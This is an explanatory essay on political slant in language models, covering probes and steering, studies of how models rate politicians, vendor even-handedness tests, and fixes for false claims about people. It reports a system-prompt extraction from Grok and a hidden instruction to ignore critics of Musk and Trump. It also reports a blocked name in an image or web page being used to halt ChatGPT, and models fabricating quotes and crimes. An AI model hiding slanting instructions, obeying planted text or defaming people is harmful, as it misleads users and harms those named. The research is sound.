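In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for partisanship in 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe on each layer's activations at the last token of each tweet to predict the party. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers, but they improved quickly and levelled off from about layer 14.

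At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of its training. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. The 64.4% is the share of correct answers when the model was asked directly, so the two figures aren't comparable. If the two parties' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to about 86% correct answers, which is still much higher than 64.4%.

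Tam's main explanation is that the model's activity contains more partisan information than its answers show. Tam adds that many tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", have no partisan content and lower the share of correct answers but not the AUC. These tweets alone can't explain the gap, because about 71% of the tweets would have to be uninformative to hold the model to 64.4%, and no probe could then reach an AUC above roughly 0.75.

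The probe also had an advantage because it learned from very many labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned about congressional tweets rather than information in the model that was missing from its answers. Tam also doesn't describe keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data. If the same members' tweets were in both the training and test data, the probe could have improved its score by recognising individual writing styles.

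A sparse autoencoder partly revealed what the direction contains. Five of the ten features that contributed most to it were recognisable political themes. One feature responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and censorship, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all by Democrats. The direction seems to combine many talking points from a particular period. In 2018, when Trump was president, attacks on the administration would presumably have indicated a Democrat.

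Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues by pushing its activity at layer 18 along the direction by 15% to 30% of the activity's overall size. After a push to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. After a push to the right, the completion described the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed a quotation about a tax increase of "20–30%" to Mo Brooks, then a former Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the quotation. The model also produced made-up statements by other real people, including the public health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky and the Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow.

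Tam argues that these aren't ordinary hallucinations, because the model picks real people whose politics match the steering and gives them plausible lines. The examples only partly support this. When the model was steered left and asked to continue "Packing the Supreme Court would be", it quoted Barack Obama as calling it a "grave threat" to democracy, an argument more typical of the right. When steered right, it defended a larger court as constitutional. It opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered. Steering seems to influence whom the model quotes more reliably than what position the quotation takes.

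It is also unclear how much of the invention comes from the partisan direction. When Tam removed the direction instead of strengthening it, the model still made up a newspaper byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley. Tam doesn't report how many quotations the model invented across the 150 prompts, or compare that number with results from the unmodified model or from pushes in random directions. Without those figures, it's possible that a strong push in any direction would have the same effect.

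Removing the direction did not make the text reliably neutral. A description of Senator Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

Steering also changed answers to some questions that don't mention politics. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. The experiments don't test Tam's conclusion that the model infers a user's politics and adapts its answers, because Tam steered the model by hand and never measured whether a user's own messages would shift it enough to change its answers.

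They also don't show where the model places any politician. Tam trained the probe on politicians' words, not their names, so the direction reflects how the model represents partisan writing. A model could recognise a Republican tweet without having any information about its author, and it could represent Brooks as a Republican without having learned how he writes.

### Whose view the direction tracks

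The prompts in the lawmaker studies asked the model to write a statement by someone else. If a probe gives a senator a conservative score, such as 0.6, the model may be representing a fact about the senator, preparing to imitate the senator's voice, or both. The score is not evidence that the model itself holds conservative views.

The scale also has no natural neutral point. Kim and colleagues used their probes on essays that the three models wrote without steering or an assigned viewpoint, and each model's essays averaged slightly to the right of zero. But when the same models wrote unsteered opinions on the same issues, GPT-4o rated those opinions left of centre. The prompts were different, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, zero on the probes' scale comes from the voting patterns of American lawmakers, so a text that scores zero may not strike readers as balanced.

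The position of a concept can also change with the role a model is playing. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from good to bad. Without an instruction, the two scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end in the liberal role (a correlation of 0.75), as were words nearer the conservative end in the conservative role (0.79). The changes were similar in seven other models with up to 70 billion weights.

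Probes trained while the model had no role gave different readings when it played a liberal and when it played a conservative. The researchers trained the probes to recognise morally acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples, on which the probes were about 99% accurate. They then tested actions that conservatives tend to approve of and liberals don't. The median probability the probes gave that such an action was acceptable was 3% to 21% when the model played a liberal and 67% to 97% when it played a conservative, depending on the type of probe. Accuracy on uncontroversial examples stayed high in both roles, so testing only on those examples would not have revealed the difference.

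Probes for lawmakers' ideology might be more reliable, since liberals and conservatives largely agree about which senators are conservative, but Kozlowski and colleagues did not test them. Steering a model along such a direction could still have different side effects in different roles. In the conservative role, for example, pushing the model towards "liberal" also pushes it towards "bad".

A model's role can also shift without any instruction. Kozlowski and colleagues cite 2026 work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that directions for factual truth can reverse during a conversation as the model takes on a role. If something similar happens with ideology, a probe that places Senator Marwick correctly in a one-line prompt could misplace her after twenty messages of political argument. The lawmaker studies used only single, short prompts, so they can't rule this out.

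## When an association with a politician is a political slant

A political slant is a difference in how a model treats political figures that the facts about them do not explain. If a probe correctly places Senator Marwick at the conservative end of a scale, the model has learned something about her, which is no more a slant than an encyclopedia calling her a conservative.

### Knowing, describing and treating

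Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Marwick and her rival, Hugh Tarrowby, who is also invented. The model may have learned that Marwick wants lower taxes and Tarrowby wants higher ones. It may describe Marwick as principled and Tarrowby as stubborn. It may write a campaign speech for Marwick but decline to write one for Tarrowby.

People use the word "bias" for three different things that each need their own test: whether a model represents a politician's positions, whether it describes the politician favourably, and whether it treats requests about the politician equally. A model can represent exactly how conservative a senator is and still be fair to everyone. It can also describe two politicians in the same friendly tone but refuse to help the supporters of one of them.

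### From a worse association to a slant

The argument that a model is slanted against a politician usually starts from an association. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. The model links politician A to worse things than politician B.
2. The facts about A and B do not explain the difference.
3. The difference affects what the model tells users or does for them.
4. So the model is slanted against A.

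Many people make the mistake of going straight from 1 to 4. For example, CLIP's Trump neuron has negative activity on pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., but how negative it is makes no difference to the rest of the model. Starbuck claims that Google's AI is biased against conservatives. Its accusations against him were false and reached users, but he would also have to show that it treats comparable people on the left better.

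Now suppose that a court convicted Tarrowby of fraud and that nobody has ever accused Marwick of a crime. A model that links Tarrowby but not Marwick to fraud has learned the facts correctly. Premise 2 is then false, so the association is not evidence of a slant.

To be accurate, the model should report Tarrowby's conviction and not invent one for Marwick. Equal treatment is better understood as handling a conviction the same way whoever has it. It can't mean equally favourable descriptions, because the model would then have to hide Tarrowby's conviction or make up something bad about Marwick. A researcher could test for equal treatment by asking the model to summarise an invented news report of a conviction, swapping the two names, and checking whether both summaries mention the conviction equally early and in equally harsh words.

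Neither standard is enough on its own. A model that invented convictions for both politicians would be treating them equally. A model can also be slanted without writing anything false. Suppose a watchdog once fined Marwick for hiding a donation. If the model brings up Tarrowby's conviction even in answers about farm policy but never mentions Marwick's fine, it applies different rules to the two politicians.

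Some definitions of neutrality are meant to cover this kind of selection. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the political neutrality of two online encyclopedias, adapts its definition from Wikipedia's policy. Under that definition, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, separates facts from opinions, and does not state seriously contested claims as facts. This would allow a prominent mention of Tarrowby's conviction in his biography but not in an article on farm policy. Editors would still have to judge what is proportionate.

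Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave that judgement to readers. They first rule out any response if another would please one side more and the other no less. Of the responses left, the neutral one is the one both sides approve of most equally. This works better for policy than for a politician's record, because Tarrowby's supporters might disapprove of any answer that mentions the conviction, even an accurate one. Stray and colleagues studied disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual disputes.

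### How models rate named politicians

Forced choices produce the most lopsided results. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the politician or party named, and asked which was more plausible. The Democrats Biden, Obama and Kennedy received positive associations 93.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the Republicans Trump, Nixon and Bush.

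A forced choice can make a tiny preference look overwhelming. If a model gives one sentence a 51% chance of being the more plausible one and always picks the likelier option, it will pick that sentence every time. The comparison also doesn't hold the facts constant, since Nixon resigned over Watergate and Kennedy did not leave office in disgrace. Premise 3 is doubtful too. Rozado objects in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that making a model choose from fixed answers doesn't reflect how people normally use it.

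Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. For some questions, the models had to compare the candidates on particular traits. They most often associated Donald Trump with words such as "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and often linked Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable".

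The facts may explain part of this. A New York jury had convicted Trump of 34 felonies in May 2024, which is relevant to "corrupt", and "divisive" partly describes how the public reacts to him. It is harder to find a fact that settles who is more compassionate. The models rated all the candidates about equally on "weak", even though the media had covered Joe Biden's age and health at length. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had put a safeguard around this topic, in which case a model can have an association that its answers don't show.

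Open-ended questions are closer to how people ordinarily use models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, with prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

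The researchers then compared how different models described the same people. This addresses premise 2 well, because the facts about a Hong Kong activist are the same whichever company built the model. American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable towards many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The language of the prompt also affected the assessments.

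Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Few people would group the companies that way politically, so this result only partly supports the paper's title. The researchers did not investigate what caused the differences. They used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Grok 1.5, so the rankings may not apply to current models.

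A difference between two models also doesn't show which of them is slanted. Buyl and colleagues, whose paper has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, refuse to call any of the models biased, because that would require a neutral position to measure from. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) quotes the co-author Tijl De Bie as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to choose what to emphasise. That is a strong objection to a single neutral biography of Tarrowby, but a weaker one to calling a model slanted when it breaks a rule that both sides accept, such as not inventing crimes.

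### The same sentence with different names

The best evidence that the facts don't explain a difference in how models treat politicians comes from a task with a fixed right answer. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. Seven models then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. The answer for a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whichever name replaces X.

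The researchers measured how much the answers varied:

inconsistency = average over all sentences of the entropy of the labels

Entropy measures how mixed a set of labels is. It is 0 if a sentence gets the same label for every name, and 1 bit if the labels split evenly between two options. All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages. They tended to label a sentence more positively when it named a left-wing or centrist politician, and more negatively when it named a right-wing or far-right one. This tendency was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family.

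Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same sex, birth year and country. Most of the difference disappeared, but some remained because the models rated women's names slightly higher, and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

The researchers conclude that political associations are the main cause. However, replacing a politician's name with a fictional one removes associations with scandals and convictions as well as with a party. The models may have been influenced by what they had learned about individuals, many of whom had received hostile news coverage. Either way, the models made a mistake, because a politician's past should not change whether a given sentence is positive. Such a mistake would matter in software that uses a model to measure how newspapers cover politicians, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would describe the same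 politicians unfairly.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used motions and votes from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and found a consistent bias against right-conservative parties in language models. Rewording the prompts did not change the pattern.

### Refusals and omissions

A study that scores only what a model writes can miss unequal treatment. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship (outright refusals) from soft censorship (selective omissions) in models' descriptions of political figures. If a model never mentioned Marwick's fine, that would be an omission.

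*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows how much evidence can be lost when bias measures leave out refusals, although it compares nationalities, not politicians. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while two other models refused none. The usual procedure filtered out the refusals before scoring, so none of the seven bias measures counted them.

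Refusals can also differ between politicians. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters saw the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt Harris, and the difference may not reflect a political slant. Anthropic released the model in March 2024, four months before Harris became a candidate, and the model often described the question as hypothetical when it refused. Cen and colleagues also found large differences between model families, with GPT models refusing the questions about candidates' traits most often and Gemini models least often.

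Researchers who count refusals have to decide how to interpret them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far models adjusted their stated views to match the user's. On climate change, Google's Gemma scored 0.20 among genuine answers, but 0.69 when the researchers counted each refusal as a centrist answer, which the paper describes as developers' usual practice. Gemma had mainly refused climate sceptics, so counting refusals as centrist answers made its stated views appear to differ more between users. Reporting refusals separately avoids this problem.

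### Exaggerating a real difference

Premise 2 can also be partly true, because a model may start from a real difference and make it too large. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, explain this with an idea from psychology. People tend to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait sets that group apart from others:

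representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair seems typically Irish because it is more than five times as common among them, although 90% of them don't have it. Similarly, suppose that 4% of one party's politicians and 1% of another's have a criminal conviction. The first party has four times the rate of convictions, but 96% of its politicians have none, and a model that associated the whole party with crime would be unfair to them.

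To look for such exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from a large American election survey. Most asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more Republican positions. The researchers asked models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on the same scales, and compared the answers with the average positions of each party's supporters:

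predicted Republican position = actual Republican position + γ × (actual Republican position − actual Democratic position)

If γ is 0, there is no exaggeration. If it is above 0, the prediction has a "kernel of truth", because it goes in the right direction but too far. Suppose Republicans really average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5. People who answered the same question about the parties had an average γ of 0.44, which would give a prediction of 4.94 for Republicans. GPT-4's average of 0.89 would give 5.39, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which both averaged 1.66, would give 6.16. On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, though γ varied a lot between questions.

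Some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate. Supporters reported their own positions, while the models estimated the party's position, and a party's leaders can be further from the centre than its voters. That difference can't easily explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people who answered the same question as the models.

The models generally placed Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left, so the exaggeration doesn't necessarily favour either party. It is most misleading about politicians who differ from their party. If Senator Marwick were a Republican who supported public health insurance, a model that relied on her party label might say she opposed it.

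Warning the model about the heuristic, asking it for reasons, or asking it to revise its answer reduced the exaggeration in some models. On a separate measure of exaggeration, GPT-4's score on the survey questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. Qwen2.5 barely changed, and the warning made Llama 3 8B worse.

### Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, a user had asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following.

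Grok's reply is more credible than the confession that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI, because a model can copy its system prompt directly from its input. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin also confirmed the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

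This instruction is a clear case of slant. It protected only two named people by directing Grok to ignore sources that criticised them, whether or not those sources were accurate, and it affected what users could read.

The problem came from the instruction rather than the model's weights. eWeek notes that Grok 3 openly criticized both Musk and Trump in the days after its release, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that Grok often contradicted Musk's views on subjects such as immigration. If anything, the model's training and the posts it retrieved pushed its answers in the opposite direction, but a one-line instruction overrode them. xAI could therefore fix the problem without retraining the model.

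xAI changed the instructions again in July 2025, this time telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes the complaints that followed. They are weaker evidence than the February case, because distrust of the media is a general rule that doesn't name anyone, and complaints don't measure how much the answers changed.

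### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for even-handedness

In July 2025 the White House required AI systems supplied by government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias that autumn.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason.

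OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The older model o3 had the most bias overall, with a score of 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. The test leaves out web search, which affects many answers about current politicians.

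Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as to defend Democratic healthcare policy and to defend Republican healthcare policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Llama 4 had the lowest even-handedness score, 66%, and the highest refusal rate, 9%.

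Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed an answer that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Agreement between models is limited reassurance, because both could miss the same bias. The seven models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way, even though they came from several developers.

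Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests are proprietary, consider only the American liberal–conservative divide, don't use human evaluations and don't define terms such as "bias" rigorously. The first objection is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. The others are mostly right, and Anthropic acknowledges that its test focuses on the United States and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

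The problem raised by Tarrowby's conviction also applies to Anthropic's criterion. If one side of a question has much better evidence, an accurate model can't give both sides equally strong support. A model could earn a high score by making the weaker case look better than it is.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate newer models' answers on 20 controversial issues, without knowing which model had written them. The table compares their results with Anthropic's. Approval is scored from 0 to 1. The two studies mostly tested different versions of each developer's models.

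| Developer | Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Both methods rank OpenAI's and Meta's models as the least balanced, which is some evidence that the methods measure something real. But readers also noticed a liberal lean in Gemini and Claude, despite their high scores on Anthropic's test. A general distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain this, because the liberal and conservative sides gave almost equal approval (0.69 and 0.68) to answers with one paragraph for each side.

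On average, Grok's answers pleased liberals and conservatives almost equally, because opposite leans on different issues roughly cancelled out. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Grok's answers were also less popular overall than the two-paragraph answers.

Changing a model's instructions can make it seem less politically slanted to users. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw several popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt led many of the models to give answers that users found more neutral and trusted more.

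These tests mainly cover issues, so a good score doesn't rule out a slant towards or against a particular politician. A model could defend both parties' healthcare policies equally well and still bring up Tarrowby's conviction in every answer about him. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare answers about politicians with similar records, check each claim against the facts, and count the model's omissions and refusals.

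## Correcting one false claim about a person

A chatbot tells users that a court convicted Edda Marwick, the minister, of fraud in 2014, although no court ever did. Marwick wants the chatbot to stop repeating the claim but keep answering questions about her career, and European law may entitle her to a correction. The company can block her name in the chatbot's replies, give the model the right facts along with each question, or edit the model's weights.

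### Blocking the name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media reported that this happened wherever the name came up in a conversation, even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

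The cause was a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the model itself could still write them.

Ars Technica traces ChatGPT's name filter to Hood, the Australian whistleblower, who gave OpenAI 28 days to deal with ChatGPT's claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica was largely speculating about why OpenAI blocked the names. A complaint doesn't seem to lead to a block automatically, since ChatGPT could still write about Mark Walters while he was suing OpenAI.

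OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon lifted that block. According to the Deccan Herald, a spokesperson would not comment on individual cases but said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. Turley's block lasted longer, and in April 2025 the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) repeatedly got the same refusal when it asked ChatGPT who he was. As long as OpenAI won't discuss individual names, outsiders can discover a block only by trying a name, so it is hard to know how many remain.

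Microsoft blocked Martin Bernklau's name only after another remedy had failed. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes how Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot to see what it would say about his articles. Copilot called him a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, and it gave out his address and telephone number. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the authorities rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations.

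The claims disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they came back within days. Futurism quotes Bernklau as saying that the promised deletion lasted three days and that Copilot then seemed to block his name completely. By then the results had been changing daily, or even hourly, for three months.

A name block keeps a chatbot from repeating the accusation, but also from saying anything else about the person. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and potential employers may no longer find Bernklau's work. The block on Hood's name prevents ChatGPT from explaining that he was the whistleblower.

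Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. If the company blocked "Edda Marwick", the nurse in Hull couldn't get help with a CV with her name at the top. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who can't use ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil is called David Mayer. According to Techdirt, one David Mayer had already been confused with a wanted man.

Other people can also exploit a block. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in barely legible lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Someone could add a blocked name to a web page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

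A narrower filter could check only replies that combine Marwick's name with a conviction. It would not affect questions about her career, but it would have to block "Marwick served time for swindling investors" and allow "no court has ever convicted Marwick of fraud". To do that, it would have to classify sentences by their meaning, and it would sometimes make mistakes. According to heise online, OpenAI argued that a filter would affect everything about the person, not just the false information.

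### Supplying the right facts

A company can instead add a correction to the model's input. Whenever a user mentions Marwick, the product could fetch an entry from a file of corrections, such as "No court has convicted Edda Marwick, the minister, of any crime", and include it with the user's message. The weights stay the same, but the model can take the answer from the added text. The company can update the entry in minutes and specify which Marwick it is about. A single line can have a large effect, as Grok's instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump showed.

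An ordinary web search is less dependable, because the conviction never happened. A biography of Marwick will give her birthplace and the offices she has held, but it probably won't mention that she has no criminal record. If the model already tends to produce the fraud claim, nothing on the page contradicts it. Pages that discuss the claim put her name next to the word "fraud". Much of the news coverage of Bernklau's case has the same problem, since it repeats the accusations in order to deny them.

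The model can also misread accurate text. Magnussen and Böhme distinguish between false information that a model retrieves and errors that it introduces while processing correct information. They consider the processing errors more relevant because most applications have the model process text. Bernklau's articles about the trials, for example, did not contain the mistake that Copilot made. heise online argues that giving Copilot those articles as sources would not have corrected it, though heise online doesn't report a test.

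A correction in the prompt also has to outweigh whatever the model's weights associate with Marwick's name. It should work best when it directly addresses the disputed claim, and worst when the association is strong and the model has to infer the correction from a long article. This prediction is based on how models recall facts, not on measurements. The company could check it by asking the model about Marwick several hundred times, in different words and with the correction in place, and counting how often it repeats the accusation.

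Like a filter, even a correction that works every time protects Marwick only inside that product.

### How ROME edits a fact

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. ROME finds the place in the model that most affects the answer and overwrites it, an approach that later methods mostly share (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, 2025).

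Suppose a model completes "Edda Marwick's criminal convictions:" with "fraud", and a researcher wants it to write "none". ROME works as follows:

1. **Locate.** The researcher scrambles the model's input at Marwick's name so that it no longer produces "fraud". The researcher then restores the original activity at one token and one layer at a time, and notes where this brings "fraud" back. This procedure is called causal tracing. It usually points to the last token of the name, here "wick", and to an MLP in one of the earlier or middle layers.
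2. **Compute a key.** The key, k, is the activity at "wick" that enters the MLP's last weight matrix, W. The researcher averages it over several texts that contain the name.
3. **Compute a value.** The matrix currently turns k into the vector Wk, which leads to "fraud". The researcher looks for another vector, v, that would lead to "none", by adjusting it in small steps while the weights stay fixed.
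4. **Change the matrix.** The researcher adds a correction to W that makes it turn k into v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C summarises the keys from a large sample of ordinary text, so u emphasises what is unusual about Marwick's key. The correction is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the output moves by

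(v − Wk) × (uᵀk′ ÷ uᵀk)

Suppose keys had only two numbers, Marwick's key was (1, 2), and u equaled it. Then uᵀk = 5. A colleague with the key (2, −1) has uᵀk′ = 0, so the edit doesn't affect him. Someone with the key (1, 1) has uᵀk′ = 3 and gets 60% of the change. The nurse in Hull gets nearly all of it if nothing before "wick" distinguishes her from the minister. That is harmless when the edit removes a conviction, but an edit to the minister's birthplace would probably change the nurse's too.

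MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Liu and colleagues give a general formula for methods of this kind, which choose the change Δ that minimises

sum over edited facts of ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖ + λ × sum over other facts of ‖(W + Δ)k − Wk‖

The first sum is small if the edits work, and the second is small if the model treats everything else as before. The number λ sets the balance between them.

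These methods are poorly suited to correcting a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. Researchers usually test them by replacing one answer with another, such as changing a person's native language from French to English. But Marwick committed no crime, so the researcher has no true answer to insert and has to choose a substitute such as "none" and hope that the model takes it to mean she is innocent.

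### Editing in realistic tests

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the model one at a time, and let the edited model answer freely. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average with Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% on the tests that earlier studies used.

The older tests helped the model in two ways. They fed it the correct answer token by token as it wrote, so a mistake on one token couldn't lead to another. They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer was "none" and the model wrote "none, apart from a 2014 conviction for fraud", such a test would score only "none" and count the edit as a success. Yang and colleagues found this kind of error when they asked an edited model when April Fools' Day ends at noon. It gave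 the target answer, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison on Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its reply lowered ROME's success rate from 78% to 56%.

The researchers also made 1,000 edits in a row, as a company might have to if many people complained. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
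|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

FT-M trains a small part of the model on the new answer. MEND uses a second network to calculate the weight changes, while WISE and GRACE store the new facts in added components. Results varied widely around the 38.5% average. GRACE almost never worked, while three methods worked more than half the time. But no method in the table made 1,000 lasting edits and left the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

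Newer methods may do better. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step with an edited fact. It reports over 80% accuracy on facts taken from free text, and better results than earlier methods on rephrased questions.

### Teaching a model that something is not true

Marwick's correction is naturally a negative statement, that no court convicted her of fraud. Liu and colleagues found that editing methods handle negation badly. They tested nine methods with 2,000 edits each. After MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B to say that a person's native language "is English", the model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time on one dataset. But it also gave that answer 69.4% of the time when the prompt ended in "is not".

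The reverse test is more worrying for Marwick. When the researchers taught the model that the language "is not English", it completed "is" with "English" 81.5% of the time, an answer it had not given before the edit. Teaching a model that Marwick was not convicted of fraud could therefore strengthen the accusation or introduce it.

This is partly because ROME-style methods take the key from the last token of the person's name. The words "is not" come after the name, so they can't affect the key. Whether the sentence affirms or denies the claim, the method changes what the model retrieves for the same key.

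Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on negation. On another dataset, the MEMIT-edited model gave the new answer after "is not" only 6.2% of the time. But teaching it the negative statement still led it to give the unwanted answer 43.6% of the time when the prompt ended in "is".

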